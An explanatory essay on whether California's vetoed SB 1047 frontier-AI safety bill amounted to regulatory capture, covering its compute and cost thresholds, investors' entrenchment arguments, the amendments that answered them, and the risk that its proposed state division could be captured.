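# Regulatory capture and conflict-of-interest charges against California's SB 1047

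## What would SB 1047 have required, and what does a charge of regulatory capture claim?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, test the models before release and hire outside auditors. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

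Venture investors and free-market analysts opposed SB 1047 partly because, they argued, it would serve private interests in the name of public safety. They said it would entrench the largest AI companies, create a regulator open to capture, and generate paying customers for firms that sell audits and safety tests. Another charge concerned Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, an AI-safety startup. Hendrycks directed the nonprofit behind one of the bill's sponsors.

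### The bill and its backers

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Legislators amended it ten times, including twice in late August, so it matters which version a critic was criticizing. The Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out models by size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

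In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, while a sponsor is an outside group that backs the bill and often helps to draft it. Wiener was the author of SB 1047, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. News reports often blur the two roles. For instance, ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* says Wiener "sponsored" the bill. The difference matters for the conflict-of-interest charge because a sponsor advocates for a bill but does not vote on it.

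### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one that both took more than 10^26 operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud-computing prices. The operations counted are the arithmetic that computers do while adjusting a model's internal parameters to fit its data, and their total is called training compute. A data center running at 10^20 operations a second, the minimum speed for a "computing cluster" under the bill, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. The committee estimated that the compute threshold was roughly ten times the training compute of any model that existed in June 2024.

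Together the two figures imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing becomes cheaper than that, a developer can pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law because it spent too little. The committee noted that the legislature might then have to change the dollar figure. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, part of the state executive, could reset the compute figure by regulation, but the dollar figure would change only with inflation.

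SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. (The text that the committee analyzed in June did not yet include the $10 million minimum.) Below the threshold, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might make from its model.

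### What developers would have had to do

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms", which the bill defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere.

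Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted version. The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, not copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) on other people's machines.

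Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of existing laws included the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similar models.

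The California Legislature's final text would also have required developers to undergo a yearly third-party audit from January 2026, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Developers could not have silenced or punished employees who took concerns to the state. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and injunctions and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, those penalties would have been up to $10 million and $30 million. Earlier drafts would have given much of the oversight to a new state division, which the August amendments replaced with a nine-member board and a larger role for the Attorney General (Kohler,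 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*).

The committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. Senator Wiener similarly described the bill as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the bill required too much, but a weaker answer to the charge of capture, because the leading companies might want everyone else to face a rule that adds almost no burden for them.

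### What economists mean by capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve a private interest instead of the public it is meant to protect. Most discussions start from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Firms have reason to want the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. They may ask for subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products or fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and truck-weight rules in Texas and Louisiana. Those rules let a truck carry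 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" and that its statistics could have innocent explanations. States with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, which Stigler took as a sign that railroads there were less threatened by trucking. But those states may have allowed heavier trucks because they had fewer people for the trucks to endanger.

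Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a higher bar for alleging capture. They define it as a repeated shift in regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They say that anyone alleging capture should offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, along with evidence that policy moved away from it and that the industry intended and plausibly caused the shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because every rule redistributes income and so benefits someone. Engstrom (2013) similarly criticizes loose claims of capture, arguing that one can't say someone diverted a policy without knowing what the policy would otherwise have been.

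Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely different regime, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefits of a rule that is still worth having. Under this distinction, proof that a company had shaped a clause of SB 1047 in its favor would have been a reason to fix the clause, but not by itself a reason to veto the bill.

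Raising rivals' costs is a narrower idea. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from a burden that falls on itself as well, if the burden falls harder on its competitors. Their model has one large firm that leads on price and a fringe of small firms that follow. A new rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less, and the market price goes up. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Let A be the rise in the large firm's average cost and M the rise in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Let m be the large firm's market share, and d and s the responsiveness of demand and of fringe supply to price. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, the large firm gains when

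A / M < 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s))

With invented values of m = 0.6, d = 1 and s = 2, the right-hand side is about 0.44. The large firm then gains from the rule as long as its own average cost rises by less than 44 percent of the rise in a rival's marginal cost.

A written protocol or a yearly audit, however, is mostly a fixed cost and adds little to the cost of serving one more customer. In Salop and Scheffman's account, fixed costs matter for a different reason. If they raise average costs far enough, some small firms leave the market and others never enter. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, the proof of safety and effectiveness required for new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010. Both may do good on balance, but large firms can bear them more easily. So a rule can favor large firms even without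 regulatory capture. The effect depends on small firms having to comply, which is why so much of the argument over SB 1047 was about its thresholds.

The analogy that critics of AI regulation use most readily comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists lobby publicly for laws that close bars on Sundays, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because they profit when their competitors close. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The analogy describes a coalition and leaves open whether the Baptists are right about drink. Applying it to SB 1047 also requires identifying the bootleggers, and critics named more than one group.

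### Three claims under one word

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 used "capture" for three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

One version of the charge is that the largest AI labs would gain from the rule itself, because they could absorb its costs and challengers could not. This is what Stigler called control over entry, and the theory of raising rivals' costs explains how it works. This version of the charge doesn't require misconduct by any official.

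The charge can also mean that the state body created by the bill would come to serve an interest other than the public's. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024), published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, uses "capture" this way, to describe regulators who come to serve those they supervise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why technology regulators may be especially prone to capture: the field moves fast, and officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from the dominant companies that have it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the process "need not be a corrupt one". It also warns that a central AI regulator would face pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, such as law, health care and the media. Critics of SB 1047 could have the same worry about safety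 advocates. Carpenter and Moss allow for that case when they mention activists who value some good, such as safety, more than the public does.

The remaining claim is that auditors and safety-testing firms would gain a market because the law would require developers to buy their services. These firms are not the regulated industry, so the claim fits only a broad definition of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes one such definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Yandle made a similar point when he suggested that lawyers and economists will tend to bring enforcement actions if doing so raises their lifetime earnings.

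Many researchers use "capture" for nearly the opposite worry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, define it as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. The 17 experts they interviewed feared mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* uses the term similarly and counts 249 instances of "corporate capture" in 100 articles about European AI legislation and three international summits. In this sense, the companies that lobbied against SB 1047 would be the ones suspected of capture, and the veto would be a possible sign of it.

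### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a private stake that could improperly influence someone's judgment in a role that others rely on. It can exist without any misconduct. The conflict is actual when the person holds both the stake and the role, and decisions in the role can affect the stake. It is potential when it would become actual only if something else happened, for example if a company in which the person owns shares entered a new line of business. It is apparent when an outsider would reasonably suspect a conflict but the stake cannot affect the person's decisions. The usual remedies are disclosure, recusal and sale of the stake. SB 1047 barred members of its own board from holding a financial interest in any entity that the board regulated, but this rule did not apply to the groups that sponsored the bill.

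A backer's conflict of interest weakens their testimony about a bill, but it does not show that the bill is bad. Legislators can read the text themselves, and a 72-hour reporting deadline has the same benefits and drawbacks whoever proposed it. But legislators who could not judge how likely a catastrophe was, or how well safety tests work, had to rely on what others told them, and a financial stake is a reason to seek a second opinion.

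### What would count as evidence

Because the bill never took effect, nobody can observe whether it would have driven companies out, what its board would have decided or what its auditors would have charged. The evidence is indirect and differs from claim to claim.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest labs gain from the rule | Heavy costs for small developers; large labs that lobby for the bill | Thresholds that leave small developers out; large labs that lobby against it |
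| The regulator comes to serve an interest | Wide discretion, weak conflict rules, dependence on one group for money or expertise | Narrow powers, appointments by several authorities, enforcement by a separate office |
| Compliance firms gain a market | Auditors or testing firms that helped to shape the mandate; few qualified sellers | A mandate that arose without them; many possible sellers; little money at stake |
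| A backer had a conflict of interest | A stake, at the time of the advocacy, in a firm that the bill could enrich | No overlap in time, or no plausible route from the bill to the firm's revenue |

None of these tests is decisive. A large lab may prefer no rule at all, and so oppose even one that would hurt its rivals more. The design of a board can show that capture was possible, but not that it would have happened. SB 53, Wiener's 2025 California law, is the closest thing to a real-world trial of SB 1047. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

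## Would the bill's costs have shut out smaller AI developers?

Investors in AI startups made the fullest case that SB 1047 would protect large companies from competition. Anjney Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview published in June 2024 (Midha, 2024). He was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

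### The investors' argument

The argument that the bill would have shut out smaller developers starts with legal costs. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on August 2 that large software companies already have "armies of lawyers", while a startup would need expensive outside counsel to prepare the yearly certification. The firm added that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) also warned of an "outsized impact" on small teams. Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation, meaning one that takes a larger share from those who have less.

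Vague duties would add to legal costs, because a company that can't tell what the law requires has to buy more advice. In the summer of 2024, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, and it defined the phrase only as something short of certainty. Andreessen Horowitz objected that AI safety had no standard tests that a startup or its auditor could rely on. It also predicted that lawyers would tell clients to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certifications less informative. About 140 AI startups signed a letter organized by Y Combinator, which funds and advises very young companies. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the letter warned that judges could interpret the bill's terms however they liked. Midha expected large companies to use their lobbyists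 to shape the definitions in their favor.

The investors didn't accept that high thresholds would protect startups. Midha argued that small developers would soon be able to reach a fixed computing threshold. Andreessen Horowitz said that developers had trained fewer than 10 models with more than 10^23 operations by 2021 and more than 40 by 2023, and that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. The firm compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a present-day smartphone.

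The argument also extends to startups that never train a large model. Many build on open-weight models that a bigger company has trained and released. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, explained that this spares them the most expensive part of the work. If SB 1047 made such releases too risky, startups would lose a cheap input even though the law did not apply to them. The Y Combinator letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), likewise stressed the role of open-source AI in "democratising access to cutting-edge technology".

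The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reached the same conclusion as the investors. Its *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry" that would push challengers out of the market.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the two investment firms on July 1 in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He mainly argued that startups had no duties under the bill, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The laboratories that could afford such models had already promised to test them. He also rejected the claim that developers might go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury requires a knowing lie, so an honest but wrong prediction about a model would not have been perjury.

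Six weeks earlier, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener had listed stricter ideas he had rejected, including automatic liability for damage, lawsuits by members of the public and a state license for releasing a frontier model. The license matters most for the entrenchment charge because licensing is the clearest way for a state to control entry, and SB 1047 did not require a license.

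Wiener also argued that the bill created little new liability, since anyone a model injures can already sue its developer, large or small. Andreessen Horowitz replied, correctly, that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. But this has little bearing on SB 1047, because the bill was mostly about deaths and physical destruction, and most of the victims would have had no contract with the developer.

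A more important disagreement was over what counts as a startup. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and that several companies in its own portfolio had raised well over that amount to train models. Wiener would have called such a company a large lab. It could be both a startup and a large lab if it was young and unprofitable but able to train a model as powerful as its biggest competitors' models. The entrenchment argument has to be about these well-funded challengers. But the bill covered only companies that spent $100 million on computing for a single model, so raising that much was not enough to bring a company under it.

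NVCA's own figures suggest that most California AI startups could not have paid for one covered training run even with all the money they had raised. The group counted more than 4,200 such startups, which had together raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. The typical startup had probably raised less, because a few very large investments pull the average up.

### How heavy a fixed cost would have been

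Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor NVCA estimated what compliance would cost. The table uses an invented figure of $2 million a year for each covered developer's lawyers, safety paperwork and yearly audit. It compares this figure with the bill's penalty for a first violation, which could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model.

| Developer | Computing cost of its largest model | Yearly compliance cost, as a share of that | Largest first penalty |
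|---|---|---|---|
| Startup below the threshold | $20 million | None | None |
| Challenger just above it | $100 million | 2% | $10 million |
| Large lab | $1 billion | 0.2% | $100 million |

The critics were right that the costs would fall proportionally more heavily on smaller developers. In this example, the challenger pays ten times as large a share as the large lab. The gap would widen if the large lab had several covered models and could use the same lawyers for all of them. The duties also lasted as long as a model stayed on the market, so a challenger that sold its model for three years would pay $6 million, or 6 percent of the original computing cost.

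Even so, a compliance cost of 2 percent a year is a small reason to abandon a $100 million project. A company that can raise that much for computing can probably raise another $2 million for compliance. The argument would have been much stronger if the true cost had been $20 million a year. Some companies might then have kept their models just below the $100 million threshold, since crossing it would have brought the full cost at once.

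The penalties rose with the size of the training run, so they were not regressive in the same way. A flat fine of $50 million, by contrast, would have taken half the computing budget of the challenger in the table and a twentieth of the large lab's. Damages, however, depend on the harm done and not on the developer's size, so an award that a large lab could pay might bankrupt a challenger. That is already true under ordinary negligence law.

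### How the thresholds changed

Early versions of SB 1047 posed a more serious threat to small developers. In April 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model with "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version set the performance standard at the level of a model trained with that much computing in 2024.

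This clause would have covered cheaper models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount they need halved every year, then after five years a model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations would match the 2024 standard and fall under the law. Training it would cost about $3 million at one dollar per 10^18 operations, the price that the bill's two thresholds imply. Many startups could afford that, so the critics had a good case.

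Wiener acknowledged in his open letter of May 20 that some people had "good faith concerns" about smaller developers. On June 5 the Legislature deleted the performance clause and added the $100 million minimum.

Midha's interview appeared two weeks later, but his argument about the threshold still depended on the deleted performance clause. He said that better algorithms would soon let developers match a 10^26-operation model with far less computing, and that the threshold would therefore come to cover small developers. Without that clause, developers who needed less computing would be less likely to cross the threshold, because it counted computing. If algorithms improved enough, even a leading lab might have been able to keep some powerful models outside the law.

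Andreessen Horowitz cited Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and called it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. But cheaper hardware would not have pushed startups over the main threshold, because a model that cost less than $100 million to train would have been exempt however many operations its training took. Engine was right that inflation and computing prices move differently, but the difference would have helped small developers, because the dollar minimum would have risen with inflation while the cost of training a given model fell.

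Midha also objected that nobody had defined training costs, and asked whether they included data, salaries, earlier training runs and the cost of a base model. The June 5 text had partly answered this by counting only computing power, at average cloud prices, which left out data and salaries. It did not specify how to treat abandoned or preliminary runs. Free-market critics also worried that the state would have a reason to inspect the accounts of companies near the $100 million threshold to confirm that they were below it. This would have been a real burden, but only for those companies.

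The same critics pointed out that one company might train a covered model and remain regulated for years, while a competitor trained an equally good model six months later for less money and escaped the law. That seems unfair to the first company, but it would hardly entrench the leaders, since it favors companies that follow over those that get there first.

Andreessen Horowitz complained that the state could move the thresholds with no "guardrails". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the state's discretion "considerably constrained". New thresholds had to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasized in his *Guide to SB 1047* that only a new law could lower the $100 million figure.

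However, Andreessen Horowitz had found a real gap in the bill's treatment of fine-tuning. Before June, a modified copy of someone else's model counted as a "derivative" however much further training it received. The June 5 text changed this for anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. Later that month the legislature replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that much fine-tuning costs $30 million, which few startups could have paid in 2024. But the bill set no minimum cost, so small companies could have reached the threshold as prices fell. The state could also have lowered the threshold from 2027, as far as the evidence allowed. In August the legislature removed both risks by adding a $10 million minimum.

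The firm weakened its case with two mistakes when it cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the fine-tuning rule would soon apply widely. Those models had used that much computing in their original training, but the rule counted only additional training of a model the bill already covered. The committee also estimated that no model was yet large enough to be covered.

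The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill placed its safety duties on "developers", and under the June text a company became one only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one beyond the threshold. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made nearly the opposite complaint. It told the committee that derivative models received "special treatment", which would encourage companies to build on the largest incumbents' models instead of training new ones. This complaint has some merit, but only for a company deciding whether to spend more than $100 million on its own model, because below that figure the bill imposed no duties on either new or modified models.

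### Complaints that the legislature met

Several other objections were sound when critics made them but much weaker by the end of August. One concerned the shutdown requirement. Wiener wrote on July 1 that it applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the bill's text at the time applied this limit to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The final bill applied it to both.

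| Complaint | Text that prompted it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient, cheap model could be covered | "Similar performance" clause | Deleted on June 5 |
| Developers had to judge a model's safety before it existed | Exemption that developers could claim before training | Deleted in June |
| A small fine-tuning project might be covered | Computing threshold with no dollar minimum | $10 million minimum |
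| The main legal standard was unfamiliar | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", as in negligence law |
| Officers might face prosecution over uncertain forecasts | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
| Developers might have to shut down copies they did not control | Limit applied only to derivatives | Limit applied to covered models too |
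| Competitors might obtain confidential safety documents | No exemption from public-records requests | Exemption for safety protocols and audit reports |

The second complaint in the table came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a "catch-22". A developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but had to test the model to find out. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption.

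Some opponents objected to provisions that had already been amended. NVCA's August 6 letter quoted a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, two months after the legislature had replaced those words. Engine, writing on the same day, still objected to safety determinations before training. The Heritage Foundation acknowledged the June 5 changes but found them insufficient because the reporting duties would burden "developers with meager resources", though such developers could not have afforded the $100 million training runs that the bill covered.

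### Startups that build on open-weight models

The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer, because the companies that release the largest ones would have been above the $100 million minimum, and their decisions affect everyone who builds on those models. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* conceded that the bill did not specifically target open-source development, but argued that it "severely penalizes" such development.

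Wiener replied that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements, and that the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the original developer's control. Both points were true of the final text. But the developer of a covered model also had to take reasonable care that other people's versions of it did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This duty was harder to meet for an open release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer. Once it has published the model's parameters, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards.

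The bill kept the original developer responsible for its model's safety until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much compute as the original training. The Assembly committee, which otherwise defended the bill, doubted that developers could meet this duty, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." A tiny amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that changes begin after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI's GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

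The final bill eased the problem somewhat. A harm counted only if a model caused or "materially" enabled it, and a developer was not responsible for harm from other software to which its model had made no material contribution. Read literally, the California Legislature's final text, as amended in August, also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the cheap modifications that worried the committee. But a court might well have rejected that reading, so a cautious developer could not have relied on it.

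Startups might have lost access to some models whose release would have done more good than harm. If tests showed that a model could not help anyone cause mass casualties, its developer could still have published it. If tests showed that it could, and that users could easily remove the safeguards, the bill was meant to prevent its release. The difficult cases are those where the tests are inconclusive. A company deciding whether to publish such a model would weigh its legal risk against its own benefit from the release. It would have little reason to count the benefit to thousands of startups, because they would pay it nothing.

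This argument seems better than the one about lawyers' fees, and it supports the same conclusion, because a startup without a good open-weight model might have to buy access from a large lab. But startups would have kept the models they were already using and lost, at most, some of the most powerful later ones. The bill imposed no duties on smaller open-weight models, and the committee estimated that every model that existed in June 2024 was far below the threshold.

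Andreessen Horowitz also worried that startups using a covered model through its developer would suddenly lose access if the Attorney General obtained a court order to shut the model down. But under the June text, the Attorney General could seek a shutdown only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### Provisions that would have helped new entrants

SB 1047 also included two measures meant to help smaller companies compete, and both became weaker as the bill advanced. The better known was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that Wiener presented in May as a source of low-cost computing for startups and academics "priced out of the AI tech boom by large companies". In June the bill directed the Department of Technology to create the cluster with the help of consultants, and allowed private donations toward it.

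The final bill promised less. It created a consortium to design a framework for CalCompute and report to the legislature by January 2026, but only if a state budget provided the money. Engine praised the idea of a public cluster but wanted the legislature to pursue it in a separate bill. The complaint that SB 1047 offered nothing to new entrants was therefore wrong, but CalCompute could not have offset any compliance costs until someone funded and built it.

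The other measure regulated prices. The June text required companies that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule and avoid unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct in setting prices and access. A cloud company that also developed AI could not have quietly charged a rival startup more than it charged a favored partner. One would expect the opposite from a bill designed to entrench large companies, since the duty fell on them and protected their smaller customers.

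The June text let cluster operators give discounts to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers, but did not mention startups. The pricing duty could therefore have put at risk the free computing credits that cloud companies offer to startups. The final bill dropped the duty, which removed both that risk and the protection the duty would have given them.

### The comparison with privacy law

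Wiener pointed to California's privacy law as evidence that regulation does not drive technology companies away. He said that people had predicted the decline of San Francisco's technology industry before, and that the industry had recovered quickly. Neither point answers the charge of entrenchment, because an industry can grow while its largest companies take a bigger share of it.

European privacy law offers a more direct test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration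 in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although an effect persisted among advertising vendors.

So a rule that binds everyone can help the largest companies, at least for some months. But the GDPR has no size threshold comparable to SB 1047's, so small advertising vendors had to comply just as Google did. Websites also had a reason to prefer large vendors, because a site may be held responsible for how its vendors handle visitors' data. SB 1047 would not have given startups that bought access to an AI model a similar duty to check on the seller. The European evidence is most relevant to the bill's early drafts, whose performance clause could eventually have covered small developers.

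### The revenue threshold in SB 53

The legislature later seems to have accepted that the cost of training a model is an imperfect measure of a company's size. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 53 in 2025, it added a requirement that a "large developer" have annual revenue of at least $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". The final law reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that has few customers but has spent $200 million of its investors' money on one model avoids those duties under SB 53, whereas it would have had to comply with SB 1047 in full.

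That startup is the well-funded challenger in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, and SB 1047 did treat it like a much richer company. A revenue threshold would have fixed this, and the legislature could have added one without changing any of the safety duties. How much its absence would have mattered depends on the cost of compliance, which can be estimated only roughly from companies' spending under SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act. SB 53, for example, doesn't require yearly audits, and its revenue threshold spares the startups whose costs would be most informative.

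## Could the state body created by the bill have been captured?

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would collect developers' safety certifications, issue guidance and, from 2027, set the computing thresholds that determined which models the law covered. Critics feared that AI companies might make the Division too lenient, because they would pay for it and know more than its staff. Another fear was that groups whose livelihoods AI threatened might make it too strict, and use a law meant to prevent catastrophes to obstruct ordinary uses of AI.

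### Companies that pay their regulator

The Foundation for American Innovation (2024), a think tank, objected to the Division's fees in *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far*, arguing that agencies funded by the industries they regulate are less accountable to voters and "more prone to regulatory capture". Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, made the same point in June in the comments on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. When a reader suggested that technology companies would use lobbyists and campaign donations to make sure the Division did nothing, Ball replied that this would be "textbook regulatory capture" and was quite likely because AI companies would be paying the Division's staff.

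The June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, limited the companies' control over the Division's funding. The Division could charge fees, including one for each certification, but only enough to cover its reasonable costs. The fees would have gone into a fund that the Division could spend only with the legislature's approval. A company therefore could not have withheld its fee because the Division was strict, or paid more because it was lenient.

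The small number of companies paying fees was a more serious problem. If five companies had split the Division's costs equally and one had stopped offering its models in California, the Division would have lost a fifth of its income. Ball doubted that companies could credibly threaten to leave, since the bill applied to anyone who distributed a covered model in the state, but a reader pointed out that a company could refuse to serve Californians. The fees would also have given the Division a reason to lower the thresholds, since more developers would then have had to pay.

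Companies can also gain influence through what they know. The AI developer Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly in July that the state agencies involved had no firsthand experience of building frontier models. The final bill required California's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In August, Anthropic expected the institute to draw partly on work with AI companies, including Anthropic, for its guidance on national security risks. The companies' views could therefore have reached California through federal guidance, regardless of who paid the state's staff.

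### Ball's schools example

Ball's main argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* was that the regulator could become too strict. He assumed that within 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the interests of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups or from politicians who depend on them. He then imagined working at the Division in a world where AI causes no catastrophes.

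The Division couldn't have approved or rejected models, so its staff would have had little to do beyond filing companies' paperwork. But they would have wanted to prove the new office's worth, and so would have looked for something to police.

Meanwhile, parents start to homeschool their children with AI or send them to private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and lay off employees. The teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political forces in California, treat this as an emergency. The teaching AI is probably one of the models the Division already regulates, since Ball expected large general-purpose models to outperform specialized ones. Legislators and unions therefore ask the Division whether the AI is biased, whether it follows the state curriculum, and whether a child could get it to explain how to make a bomb.

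The Division has no authority to investigate these questions, but it has the expertise, and its budget may be at risk if it seems unhelpful. Its staff reread the company's safety certification and decide that the "reasonable assurance" it offers isn't good enough. They or the Attorney General send a stern letter, then perhaps a subpoena, and finally file a lawsuit. The legislature rewards the Division with more staff and wider powers. If the schools use a fine-tuned model, the Division can also lower the computing threshold for fine-tuning, perhaps far enough to cover nearly every model used in education.

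Ball said that schools were only an illustration and that any well-connected group could play the same role. The early steps of his scenario are plausible, but the lawsuit is less so. The bill's safety duties concerned only catastrophic harms, so a biased history lesson would not have violated them. The June text let the Division advise the Attorney General about violations, but its list of the Division's powers did not include issuing subpoenas or suing. Even so, an investigation costs a company money and damages its reputation even if it never reaches court, and a vague legal standard makes it easier to find a pretext for one.

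Ball also overstated the Division's power when he said it could change the fine-tuning threshold "at will". The bill tied any change to scientific evidence, so a court might well have struck down a threshold that the Division had designed to protect teachers.

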